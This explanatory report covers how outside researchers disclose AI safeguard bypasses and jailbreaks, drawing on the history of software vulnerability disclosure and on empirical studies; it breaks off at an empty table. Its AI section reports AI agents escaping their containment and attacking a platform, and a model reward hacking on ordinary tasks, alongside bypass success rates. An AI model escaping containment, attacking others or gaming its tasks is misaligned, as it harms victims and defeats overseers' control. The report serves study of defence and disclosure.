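# Disclosure norms for third parties who find safeguard failures in frontier AI models

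## What counts as a safeguard failure, and who finds them?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The knowledge that lets such a model help a chemistry student or debug a program could also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Developers, the companies that train these models, therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Safeguards sometimes fail, and many of the failures are found by people outside the company, who must then decide whom to tell, when to publish and how much to reveal. Disclosure norms are the shared expectations that guide those decisions. Software security has had such norms for decades, but they are still taking shape for AI models, and finders and developers do not always agree even on whether a failure has occurred.

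### The layers and how each one fails

Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring as the four layers of safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026.

Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, and it fails when the model complies anyway. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the user's request or the model's answer during the conversation and block what looks dangerous. They fail when they let through something they should have stopped. Blocking an innocent request is also an error, but it is a different problem. Access controls determine who may use which version of a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in security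 or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Access controls would fail if someone obtained the less restricted Mythos under false pretences. Offline monitoring searches past use for patterns of abuse, and it fails when an abusive account continues unnoticed.

Other developers build similar stacks with their own additions. For example, OpenAI trained its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

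Because the layers overlap, a failure in one need not lead to harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Someone can get a request in this band past the classifiers and still obtain nothing dangerous.

The question of whether such a case counts as a safeguard failure came up within days of Fable 5's launch, when researchers at Amazon got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic held that this was routine defensive work inside the margin, but the US government responded to the same report with export controls that took the model offline. Around the same time, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a public allegation of a bypass.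 It seems cleanest to say that a safeguard has failed whenever someone gets the model to do what the developer had set it to block, and to assess the seriousness of the failure separately. Anthropic's own terminology allows for this, since it classifies such cases as "minor" jailbreaks.

### Bypasses, narrow and universal

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a company might forbid its reading-club assistant to reveal how any novel ends. A narrow bypass would be an odd way of asking that makes the assistant give away the ending of one particular detective story and nothing else. A universal bypass would be a paragraph that, placed before a question about almost any book, produces the ending. If the same paragraph also works on a competitor's assistant, the bypass transfers.

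Universal bypasses are widely considered more worrying than other bypasses, but "universal" has no fixed threshold. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, calls a bypass universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a less precise definition in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), where the same added text must work across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. A technique that worked on nearly all cyberattack requests but no chemical weapons requests would be universal by FAR.AI's definition, but might not be on a strict reading of CNAS's. So when a developer announces that testers found no universal bypass, readers need to know which definition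 the testers used.

Longpre and Appel observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones, and that researchers who report flaws tend to tell a single developer and leave out the other affected firms. Flaws can also persist from one model to the next within a company. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), an already public bypass written for the previous model worked on it without any changes.

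### Three things that are not bypasses

A conventional security flaw is a hole in the company's computer systems. It might let an intruder steal company data or read other customers' accounts, and it could exist even if the model refused every harmful request. The distinction matters because many companies exclude bypasses from their programmes for reporting such flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among these companies.

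Behavioural faults appear in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to bypass a safeguard. One familiar example is flattery, such as praising a bad business plan because agreement pleases the user. Another is cheating on assigned work, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs safety tests and public contests, measures both separately from resistance to attack. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, tested in November 2026, cheated in 18.6% of runs on ordinary tasks. This fault is worth publishing, and doing so gives attackers little to use, so the case for secrecy is much weaker than for a bypass.

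Finally, a safeguard can fail because a model acts on its own. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) working inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026). The agents broke out of environments meant to contain them, whereas a bypass requires a person who wants something the developer has forbidden. This changes the disclosure problem because there is a victim to warn and the developer holds most of the evidence.

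What counts as a safeguard failure is not always clear. Some users call it a jailbreak when they get a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives it. Anthropic does not count this as a jailbreak for safety purposes and publishes those prompts itself. Longpre and Appel use the broad word "flaw" for almost everything in this section, including bad mental health advice. That breadth suits a general reporting form, but the narrower category of safeguard failures is more useful for deciding what to keep quiet and for how long.

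### Who does the testing

Longpre and Appel sort testing by its independence from the developer. First-party testing is done in-house, second-party testing by outsiders under contract to the developer, and third-party testing by people with no contractual relationship to it. They note grey areas along the whole spectrum, and most well-known finders fall into one. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers and also publishes rankings that embarrass some developers. Participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, are not employees, yet they may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what they can tell others.

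Government institutes are harder still to classify as third parties. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is independent of the developers, but OpenAI has given it unreleased prototypes of safeguards and versions of models with certain guardrails removed, and has let it have individual safeguard layers switched off during a test. Ordinary outsiders have none of this access. They can see that a model gave a forbidden answer, but they usually cannot tell which layer failed or whether the developer's monitoring caught the exchange later.

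Finders want different things from disclosure depending on who they are. Academics and research institutes want results they can publish and others can check, and an academic who must keep findings private indefinitely loses most of the reason for doing the work. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), for example, researchers tried 7,826 harmful requests against two Claude models with four families of automated attack, then had three other models vote on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks, but the researchers concluded that aggregate figures understated the remaining weakness.

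Independent researchers often work without institutional support, and they want credit, legal protection, sometimes money, and the freedom to talk about what they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current bounty programmes require researchers to give up that freedom in exchange for money. Both have a stake in the issue, since Barton-Cooper has personally reported bypasses and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They suggest that NDAs may already be keeping capable people out of bounty programmes, but their evidence is thin, consisting of critical comments on an online forum, including one from a user who found the subject interesting but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. They also cite Anthropic's warning that people who find a bypass may be tempted to sell it on a black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid channel for reporting it.

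Non-profit evaluators such as FAR.AI want to compare developers so that the public and policymakers can see which ones lag. A private fix at one company does little for that purpose. Government institutes want stronger safeguards before release and a reliable picture of the threat for their own governments. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore do much of their work in private and publish selectively.

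Customers and rival companies have the most complicated motives. Amazon, which is both, sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it has reason to want the weakness fixed quietly. It also trains its own models, so it could gain from a competitor's embarrassment. Anthropic describes the two companies as working closely together on the June findings, and there is no need to suspect Amazon of bad faith. Still, rivalry is relevant when judging a competitor's public claim about a bypass.

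### The finder's three decisions

Whom to notify, when to publish and how much detail to give are separate decisions, although arguments about disclosure often treat them as one. For example, a finder can tell a government and never publish, or announce on the first day that a bypass exists but keep the method private for months.

UK AISI found universal bypasses of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before OpenAI released the model in mid-2026, according to the security firm Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card (the safety document a developer issues with a model). The institute told OpenAI first, and OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and put mitigations in place before release. The public then learned, without being given a working attack, that the bypasses had existed, that some had taken only hours to develop, and that they held up over long tasks.

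A finder can say only that a bypass exists for a certain model, or can add the domain and the success rate, then the general type of technique, then the exact text that works. The model's answer needs separate treatment because it can stay dangerous after the developer fixes the weakness, as instructions for a weapon would. The exact text becomes much less useful to an attacker after a fix, at least against that model. An embargo, the period during which those who know of a flaw keep it private, can therefore make a method safer to publish, but not a harmful output.

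### How often outsiders still get through

The stakes depend on whether anyone would misuse bypasses and whether bypasses remain common. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in bypass techniques to get help with weapons and attack planning. A good deal of evidence also shows that safeguards have become much stronger at some companies, but no company's are reliable.

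In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that the institute had found universal bypasses in every system it had tested. But Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's experts needed to find one had grown from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In April 2026, they needed six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to CNAS. Digital Watch reported that this bypass worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. These teams are skilled and often have privileged access, so their results are stronger evidence that bypasses exist than that an ordinary attacker could find them.

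Outsiders with less access have had a harder time against the best-defended models. Before Fable 5's launch, a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that participants found no universal bypass, only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. In a July 2026 comparison of companies' models, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal bypass. Finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

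That last result is consistent with UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had mitigated the institute's specific attacks before release, and FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known techniques, whereas a skilled human team can invent new ones. Days after the FAR.AI results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal bypass that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A result of "none found" is best read as describing how much effort the testers put in.

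The newest models have improved again, but their safeguards can still be bypassed. In November 2026, Gray Swan measured the chance that a single bypass attempt would succeed. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively. These rates are for individual breaks and do not directly measure universal ones. Small rates still add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, fifty tries at 1.4% would give about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and account monitoring is partly meant to catch people who keep trying, so the true odds could be well below or above that.

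Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and produced 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. At least one break was achieved by 1,179 participants, which suggests that the people who could someday have a bypass to report far outnumber the few institutes and non-profits whose findings make the news.

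## Why did security researchers argue over full and coordinated disclosure?

People who found flaws in ordinary software faced the same three decisions long before AI models had safeguards to bypass, and they argued about them for decades. Most of the rules that people now propose to borrow for AI came out of that argument. Some vendors and many people in military security preferred to keep flaws secret. Supporters of full disclosure wanted every detail published at once or soon afterwards. Supporters of coordinated disclosure wanted finders to tell the vendor first and publish later, but they disagreed about whether to wait for the vendor's fix or hold the vendor to a deadline.

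### Secrecy and the reaction against it

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre has coordinated the disclosure of flaws ever since, according to its guide, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

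In its early years, CERT/CC passed reports of flaws to vendors and published them only once a fix existed. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and widely read security writer, wrote in his November 2001 newsletter that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, that some threatened the researchers instead, and that many flaws went unfixed for years.

Few people defended permanent secrecy as a general policy for software, but there is a serious argument for it in some circumstances. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, made that argument in a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. He begins with a military base, which nobody expects to publish the location of its booby traps. In another example, the defenders have patched everything they can, but one flaw remains. Announcing that flaw would tell more attackers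 where to strike and give the defenders nothing new to do.

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993 for people who had lost patience with CERT/CC's approach. Subscribers posted flaws in full, often with exploit code (a program that uses the flaw to attack). Administrators who read a post could test their machines and switch off a vulnerable service that afternoon. The vendor found out at the same time as its customers, which was intentionally embarrassing.

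Many Bugtraq posters did tell the vendor first, but they decided how long to wait before publishing. In October 2000 a researcher using the name rain forest puppy published *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, terms that any finder could adopt. The vendor had five working days to reply and then had to send an update at least every five working days. If it went silent, the finder could publish. Under the policy's question-and-answer section, vendors that keep communicating get whatever time they need to fix the flaw, within reason, though the finder has no obligation to wait at all. As compensation, rain forest puppy mainly had credit in mind, and the policy discourages payments that someone could mistake for extortion, an attitude that bug bounties have since overturned.

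CERT/CC changed its policy in the same month. CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that, from 9 October 2000, it would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed exceptions for flaws already under attack, for especially serious or trivial threats, and for flaws that could be fixed only by changing an established standard. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code. The 45-day rule remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC's willingness to wait had driven people to Bugtraq, but it now had a fixed deadline. The best-known policy from the hacker side had none as long as the vendor stayed in touch.

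### Did published exploits arm the attackers?

A year later, Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, attacked the practice of publishing exploits. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) named five worms from that year, including Code Red and Nimda, and argued that the security community had supplied the blueprints for them. Each worm used a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. The worms also used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical code.

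Culp also disputed the benefits that supporters of full disclosure claimed. He argued that administrators do not need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, just as people can take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Nor had publication frightened users into protecting themselves, since few had installed the patches, some of which had been available for up to a year before the worms struck. If openness kept leading to attacks, he said, vendors would stop being open.

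He wanted finders to report a flaw to the vendor and work with it until the patch was ready. They would then publish which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves, but not instructions for exploiting the flaw.

According to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it. eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft's security team of blaming others for its own mistakes. Both pieces were openly hostile, so they are better evidence of the mood than of how opinion divided.

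Schneier's newsletter article was partly a reply to Culp, who had compared publishing exploits to yelling "fire" in a crowded movie house. Schneier replied that the fire was real, since the flaws existed whether or not anyone mentioned them. He thought vendors fixed flaws mainly because of public pressure. In 2007 he added an economic argument that customers bear most of the cost of insecure software, so vendors tend to treat flaws as a public relations problem and see little problem in one that nobody has heard about.

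Culp had good evidence about how much detail to publish, even after a fix, but little about when to publish it, so his evidence supported a narrower claim than the one he made. The copied code shows that publication saved the worm writers work. A later statistical study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, also found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. But by Culp's own account, the patches came out long before the worms, so making finders wait for a patch would not have stopped the worms.

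Withholding details also has limits, because a skilled attacker can compare the software before and after a patch and work out what was wrong. Rain forest puppy considered partial warnings futile because they prompted other researchers to look for the flaw, and some of them would not follow any policy. On this view, a finder who disclosed anything should disclose everything. That seems too strong, because working out a flaw from a hint or a patch takes time and skill, and the people Culp worried about most were relative novices who needed someone else's finished code.

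### Whose responsibility?

Culp called his preferred practice "responsible", and others soon gave the word a different meaning. In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake proposed a common disclosure procedure to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Wysopal had contributed to the first version of RFPolicy under the name Weld Pond. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) defined "responsible" as following a "formal, repeatable process" and gave the vendor at least as many duties as the finder.

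Under their draft, a vendor had to be easy to reach, even for people who were not its customers. It had to acknowledge a report within seven days, and it was supposed to send weekly updates and try to fix the flaw within 30 days. If it missed that target, it had to give specific reasons. If it knew that other vendors used the same code, it had to warn them or tell a coordinator. The finder was supposed to grant extensions to a vendor acting in good faith and bring in a coordinator if talks broke down. After the fix, the vendor could ask the finder to wait up to 30 days before releasing details that would help attackers.

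The proposal was a fairly balanced bargain, but it never became an IETF standard. Fisher (2002), in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, reported that the two men had withdrawn it by late March. The IETF deals with technical matters, and rules about how people should treat each other were outside its scope.

The term "responsible disclosure" stayed in use and remained contentious. If waiting for the vendor is "responsible", then a finder who publishes after being ignored for a year is irresponsible by definition, while the term doesn't cover the vendor's conduct. Google's security researchers made this complaint in July 2010. They wrote that vendors were invoking responsible disclosure to leave flaws unfixed, sometimes for years, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing serious flaws in widely used software. That same week, Microsoft replaced the term with "coordinated vulnerability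 disclosure", but it still wanted finders to withhold details until a fix was out, except for flaws already under attack.

The newer term, "coordinated disclosure," is ambiguous in a different way from "responsible disclosure." Google's Project Zero (2019) uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for an arrangement in which the vendor always sets the disclosure date, while CERT/CC uses it for its own process, which has a 45-day deadline. A company and a researcher can therefore both endorse coordinated disclosure and still disagree about who sets the date, the issue that matters most to them. The older term also remains in use, and Schneier used it as recently as August 2025.

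### Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for serious flaws in widely used software, whoever made it. Project Zero says its researchers had tried letting vendors choose when flaws were disclosed for more than a decade before that, but many fixes took over six months and some never arrived. The team therefore gave every vendor, including Google, 90 days before disclosure and stated the deadline in each report. It has adjusted the rule several times since.

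| In force from | Vendor's time to fix | When the details come out |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 90 days | With the fix, or on day 90 if there is none |
| February 2015 | 90 days, plus up to 14 if a fix is on its way | With the fix, or at the deadline |
| January 2020 | As before | On day 90, even if the fix came much earlier |
| April 2021 | As before | 30 days after the fix, or at the deadline if there is none |
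| July 2025 (trial) | As before | As before, but the team announces within about a week that it has filed a report |

Most of these changes responded to complaints from vendors. The 14-day extension covered cases such as a monthly update due two days after the deadline. The team tried the 2020 rule hoping that vendors would fix flaws sooner, since a vendor that fixed a flaw on day 20 would gain 70 days for its users to install the patch before the details were published. Willis (2021), who announced the next version for the team, reported that fixes did not arrive noticeably sooner. That version set separate periods for writing a patch and installing it. Willis admitted that this was a slight step back from rapid publication and expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022. More than five years later, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* still allows 90 and 30 days.

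If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets seven days to fix it, with a possible three-day extension. Project Zero lists only ten exceptions among 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that it kept private for 216 days.

The 2025 trial addressed a different delay. A chip maker may fix a flaw in its own code months before the phone makers that use the chip pass the fix on to their customers. Willis (2025) hoped that a notice naming the vendor, the product and the relevant dates would prompt those phone makers to ask questions. The notice contains no technical details, and Willis thought the existence of a flaw was neither surprising nor useful to attackers. This is nearly the opposite of rain forest puppy's view of partial warnings. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

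The trial was still running in November 2026. On 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The team evidently applies its deadlines to its own employer too, but the threat of publication had not led Google to fix those five flaws on time.

Project Zero also publishes the details of a flaw immediately if the vendor says it will not fix it. It reasons that the vendor has decided the flaw is not a security problem, so there is no security reason to withhold the details. If an AI company rejects a report of a bypass as out of scope, the finder might want to do the same. But the reasoning holds only if the vendor is right that the flaw is harmless.

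### What attackers know and what users can do

Deadlines make sense only if delay does harm. If only the finder and the vendor know about a flaw, the vendor can take its time. Google (2015) argued that capable attackers often already know about a flaw in a prominent product by the time Google finds it, because people invest far more in looking for flaws to attack than in looking for flaws to defend against. Project Zero later said, more cautiously, that it cannot know whether an attacker has already found a particular flaw, but that this happens regularly enough to influence its policy.

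Even if some attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service, already know about a flaw, publishing it also informs petty criminals. Project Zero responds to this objection that modern attacks usually chain several flaws together, and that it normally publishes only one of them. Anyone able to build the rest of the chain could probably have found a substitute for that flaw. The team also says that a fix usually arrives soon after a missed deadline, so the dangerous period is short.

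This is a good answer for flaws of that kind, and Project Zero acknowledges its limits. Opportunistic attackers wait for published flaws that need little further work, and they can quickly use a complete, working attack. The argument would be very weak for a flaw that anyone could exploit by pasting a paragraph of text.

Users bear the risk while the vendor works on a fix. If they know about a flaw, they can turn off the affected feature, watch for intruders or switch to another product. Culp replied that in the vast majority of cases the only protection is the patch. Christey and Wysopal thought that most customers did not care about the details of a flaw, but that a small share relied on them to check that the patch worked or to write tools that would detect an attack. Withholding details may even hurt these customers more than it hurts attackers. Project Zero notes that attackers study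 patches to recover the missing information, and few defenders have the resources to do the same.

Still, Culp was willing to publish which product was affected, what the danger was and what to do about it, and that would serve most users well. Their need to know is a strong reason to tell them promptly that a flaw exists, but a much weaker reason to give everyone the exploit.

### Swire's conditions

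Swire developed his 2001 draft into an article published in 2004. He was struck that computer security experts said "there is no security through obscurity" while the military taught that "loose lips sink ships". Each side seemed right to him about its own circumstances, so he tried to work out which circumstances mattered. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his model considers how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Swire named each of the four combinations of high and low help.

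| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: secrecy gains little | Military: keep it secret |

Swire used the example of a pit covered with leaves to decide where a case belongs. The pit works well against the first intruder but badly if intruders come every night, survive to learn where it is and tell their friends, unless the defender keeps digging new pits in new places. Attacks on mass-market software are like the nightly visits, because an attacker can buy a copy, try thousands of approaches at home and post whatever works. Drawing on what his sons had told him, Swire compared this to video games, whose players post secrets online for others to use almost as soon as a game comes out.

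Swire posted a draft to the Full Disclosure mailing list in August 2004, where it got a rough reception. Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, rejected the comparison between computer and physical security altogether, arguing that people notice when someone steals their chair but may never know that someone has broken into their computer. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, replied that the relevant factors were the number of attacks and how much attackers learned and communicated, all of which could be high or low in either setting.

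The security writer Adam Shostack raised a more damaging objection in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Defenders have to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and Shostack thought this was harder than Swire had allowed. If defenders guess too low, they will keep withholding information that attackers already have. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard. Swire's model also can't settle close cases, because it uses only "high" and "low" instead of numbers. It is more useful for finding exactly where two people disagree.

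Restated as conditions that someone could check for a new kind of flaw, Swire's model favours disclosure to the extent that:

- attackers already know about the flaw, or could do little with what the finder would publish;
- attackers can try repeatedly at low cost, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, so that the secret would not last long anyway;
- publication would lead to a better defence, because outsiders could help to design one or because the vendor could build one and needs a push;
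- the people who have to act are numerous and scattered, and nobody can warn them without warning the attackers as well;
- nobody has the authority to put the defence in place for everyone.

A flaw in a popular desktop program in 2004 would typically have met most of these conditions. The last two apply very differently to a service that a company runs on its own computers, where its engineers can install a fix for every customer overnight. Customers may still want to know about their risk, but they have no patch to install, and much of the case for publishing depends on whether the company would have acted without the pressure.

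## Does the threat of publication speed up fixes, and at what cost?

Publishing a flaw can push the vendor to fix it, but it also informs attackers. If the finder waits, the vendor has more time to fix the flaw, but users remain exposed to anyone else who discovers it. Researchers have tried to measure each effect for ordinary software, with mixed success.

### How much sooner do patches arrive?

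In the early 2000s, some flaws became public before the vendor had a patch, while others stayed private until the patch was ready, so economists could compare the two groups. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which by then ran Bugtraq. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

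The 137% is the increase in the chance that a patch will arrive at any given moment if it has not arrived already. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), described the effect as a nearly two-and-a-half-fold rise. If that chance were the same every day, multiplying it by 2.37 would cut the average wait to about 42% of its former length. A saving of 29 days would then mean a drop from roughly 50 days to 21.

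Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors were faster with flaws that CERT/CC had handled, which Arora and colleagues thought might be because CERT/CC communicated well and its analysis was valuable. If so, a competent coordinator can speed up a fix without publishing anything.

The study was observational, and the flaws people chose to publish may have been unusual. The true effect would be larger than the estimate if they published mostly when a vendor was stalling, and smaller if they published mostly when a patch was nearly ready. The data are also from 2001–2003, according to Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-plotted them. The direction of the result is more reliable than the 29-day figure.

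All of this concerns flaws that became public, whereas a deadline is meant to get a flaw fixed before then. The best-known figures on deadlines come from Project Zero, which reviewed its own record in 2022. Of the 376 flaws it had reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021, vendors had fixed 351, or 93.4%. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Project Zero says that many fixes took over six months before it had deadlines.

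That is a large improvement, but Project Zero gives every vendor a deadline, so there is no comparison group. Vendors also got better at shipping updates over the same years, and a report from Google may get more attention than one from a graduate student. The figures show that large vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but not how much of the improvement the deadline caused.

### How long should the vendor get?

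*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public-spirited body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses and announces how long it will keep a flaw private. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor usually takes longer than would be best for society, because its customers bear part of the harm from delay.

A simple example shows how much a vendor can delay a patch when its customers bear some of the losses. Suppose that finishing the patch in t days costs the vendor K/t, so faster work costs more, and that customers lose c for every day they wait. The total cost, K/t + ct, is lowest when t = √(K/c). If the vendor bears only a share s of its customers' losses, it will choose t = √(K/(sc)) instead. A vendor that bears a quarter of the losses therefore takes twice as long as it should, or 80 days instead of 40.

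A deadline puts pressure on the vendor because losses, including those the vendor bears, rise sharply once attackers can read about the flaw. Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that whoever sets the deadline should shorten the waiting period to speed up the patch. They also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch, and that the period can be shorter still if some users can protect themselves without one.

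The model shows why a deadline can help, but it doesn't show whether 45 or 90 days is right, because that depends on costs that a finder outside the company rarely knows. It also assumes that the vendor believes the threat. A finder who might back down has less influence than CERT/CC, and one who carries out the threat may hurt users in that case to make future deadlines credible.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also models how users respond. The vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and each user decides whether the protection is worth the trouble of installing it. A hacker can either use the disclosed flaw against people who skip the update or pay to search for a new one. Disclosure can be the best policy only when that search is cheap. If it is expensive, the update reveals a flaw that the hacker would otherwise have struggled to find.

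### What do attackers do with a published flaw?

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, the statistical study mentioned earlier, gives the clearest evidence of the harm publication can do. It used alerts from companies' intrusion-detection systems to compare flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, and the first attack tended to come sooner.

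The total volume of attacks, however, was about the same. Full disclosure mostly made attacks happen earlier, when fewer users had protected themselves. The effect was also stronger when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all.

Detection systems are best at recognising attacks that someone has already described, so this kind of data probably undercounts attacks that use undisclosed flaws. The study is therefore good evidence about how much detail to publish, but weaker evidence about whether users would be safer if nobody published at all.

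### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. In 2017, two research teams estimated how often a second party independently finds a flaw that someone is keeping private, and their estimates differed widely.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly released fix. The collection covered 2002 to 2016 and belonged to a research group they call BUSBY. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the collection in a typical 90-day period, about 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

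*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A second party had also reported 12.7% of the flaws. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

Those are the revised figures. An earlier version of the paper, described in Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, put the overall rate at 15% to 20% a year and suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues later found that some of the Chrome "duplicates" were cases where Google's automated testing system, or one person, had reported the same flaw twice. They removed these cases and dropped the section on government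 stockpiles.

The two teams measured different things. BUSBY's researchers kept flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, and they may have used different methods and looked in different places than people who report flaws to vendors. In the BUSBY data, a match also required the flaw to become public. Herr and colleagues counted a match when any two parties, including the vendor's own staff, reported the same flaw to the vendor before the patch came out, and they assumed nothing about the parties' skill.

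Both methods miss some rediscoveries, because a criminal who finds a flaw that BUSBY also holds, or that Google is fixing, will not usually announce it. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so the data does not count it as a rediscovery.

The higher estimate is probably more relevant to a finder who has just reported a flaw, because it measures time from the first report to the vendor. The lower estimate describes a stockpile of mixed ages, whose older flaws have already survived for years. Even in BUSBY's collection, a quarter of exploits lasted about a year and a half or less, though some may have ended for reasons other than rediscovery.

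### What is the risk during a 90-day embargo?

If other people find a flaw at a constant rate r, the chance that at least one of them has found it by time T is 1 − exp(−rT). A yearly probability p converts to a yearly rate of r = −ln(1 − p). If p is 5.7%, r is about 0.059, and the chance that someone else finds the flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%.

Now suppose the chance is 50% a month, a made-up figure far above anything in the two studies. The flaw then has a one-in-eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of staying secret for three months, so the risk over that period is 87.5%.

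These cases call for different decisions. At 1.4%, an attacker is unlikely to know about an unfixed flaw on day 90, and publishing it makes it nearly certain that one will. Publishing then makes sense only if it leads to a much faster fix, gives users a way to protect themselves or keeps later deadlines credible. At 87.5%, the flaw is probably no longer secret, so publishing it does much less harm.

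In practice, though, the rate of rediscovery is not constant. The table compares the 90-day risk the formula predicts from each yearly figure with the risk the researchers observed.

| Flaws | Found again within a year | 90-day risk predicted by a constant rate | 90-day risk observed |
|---|---|---|---|
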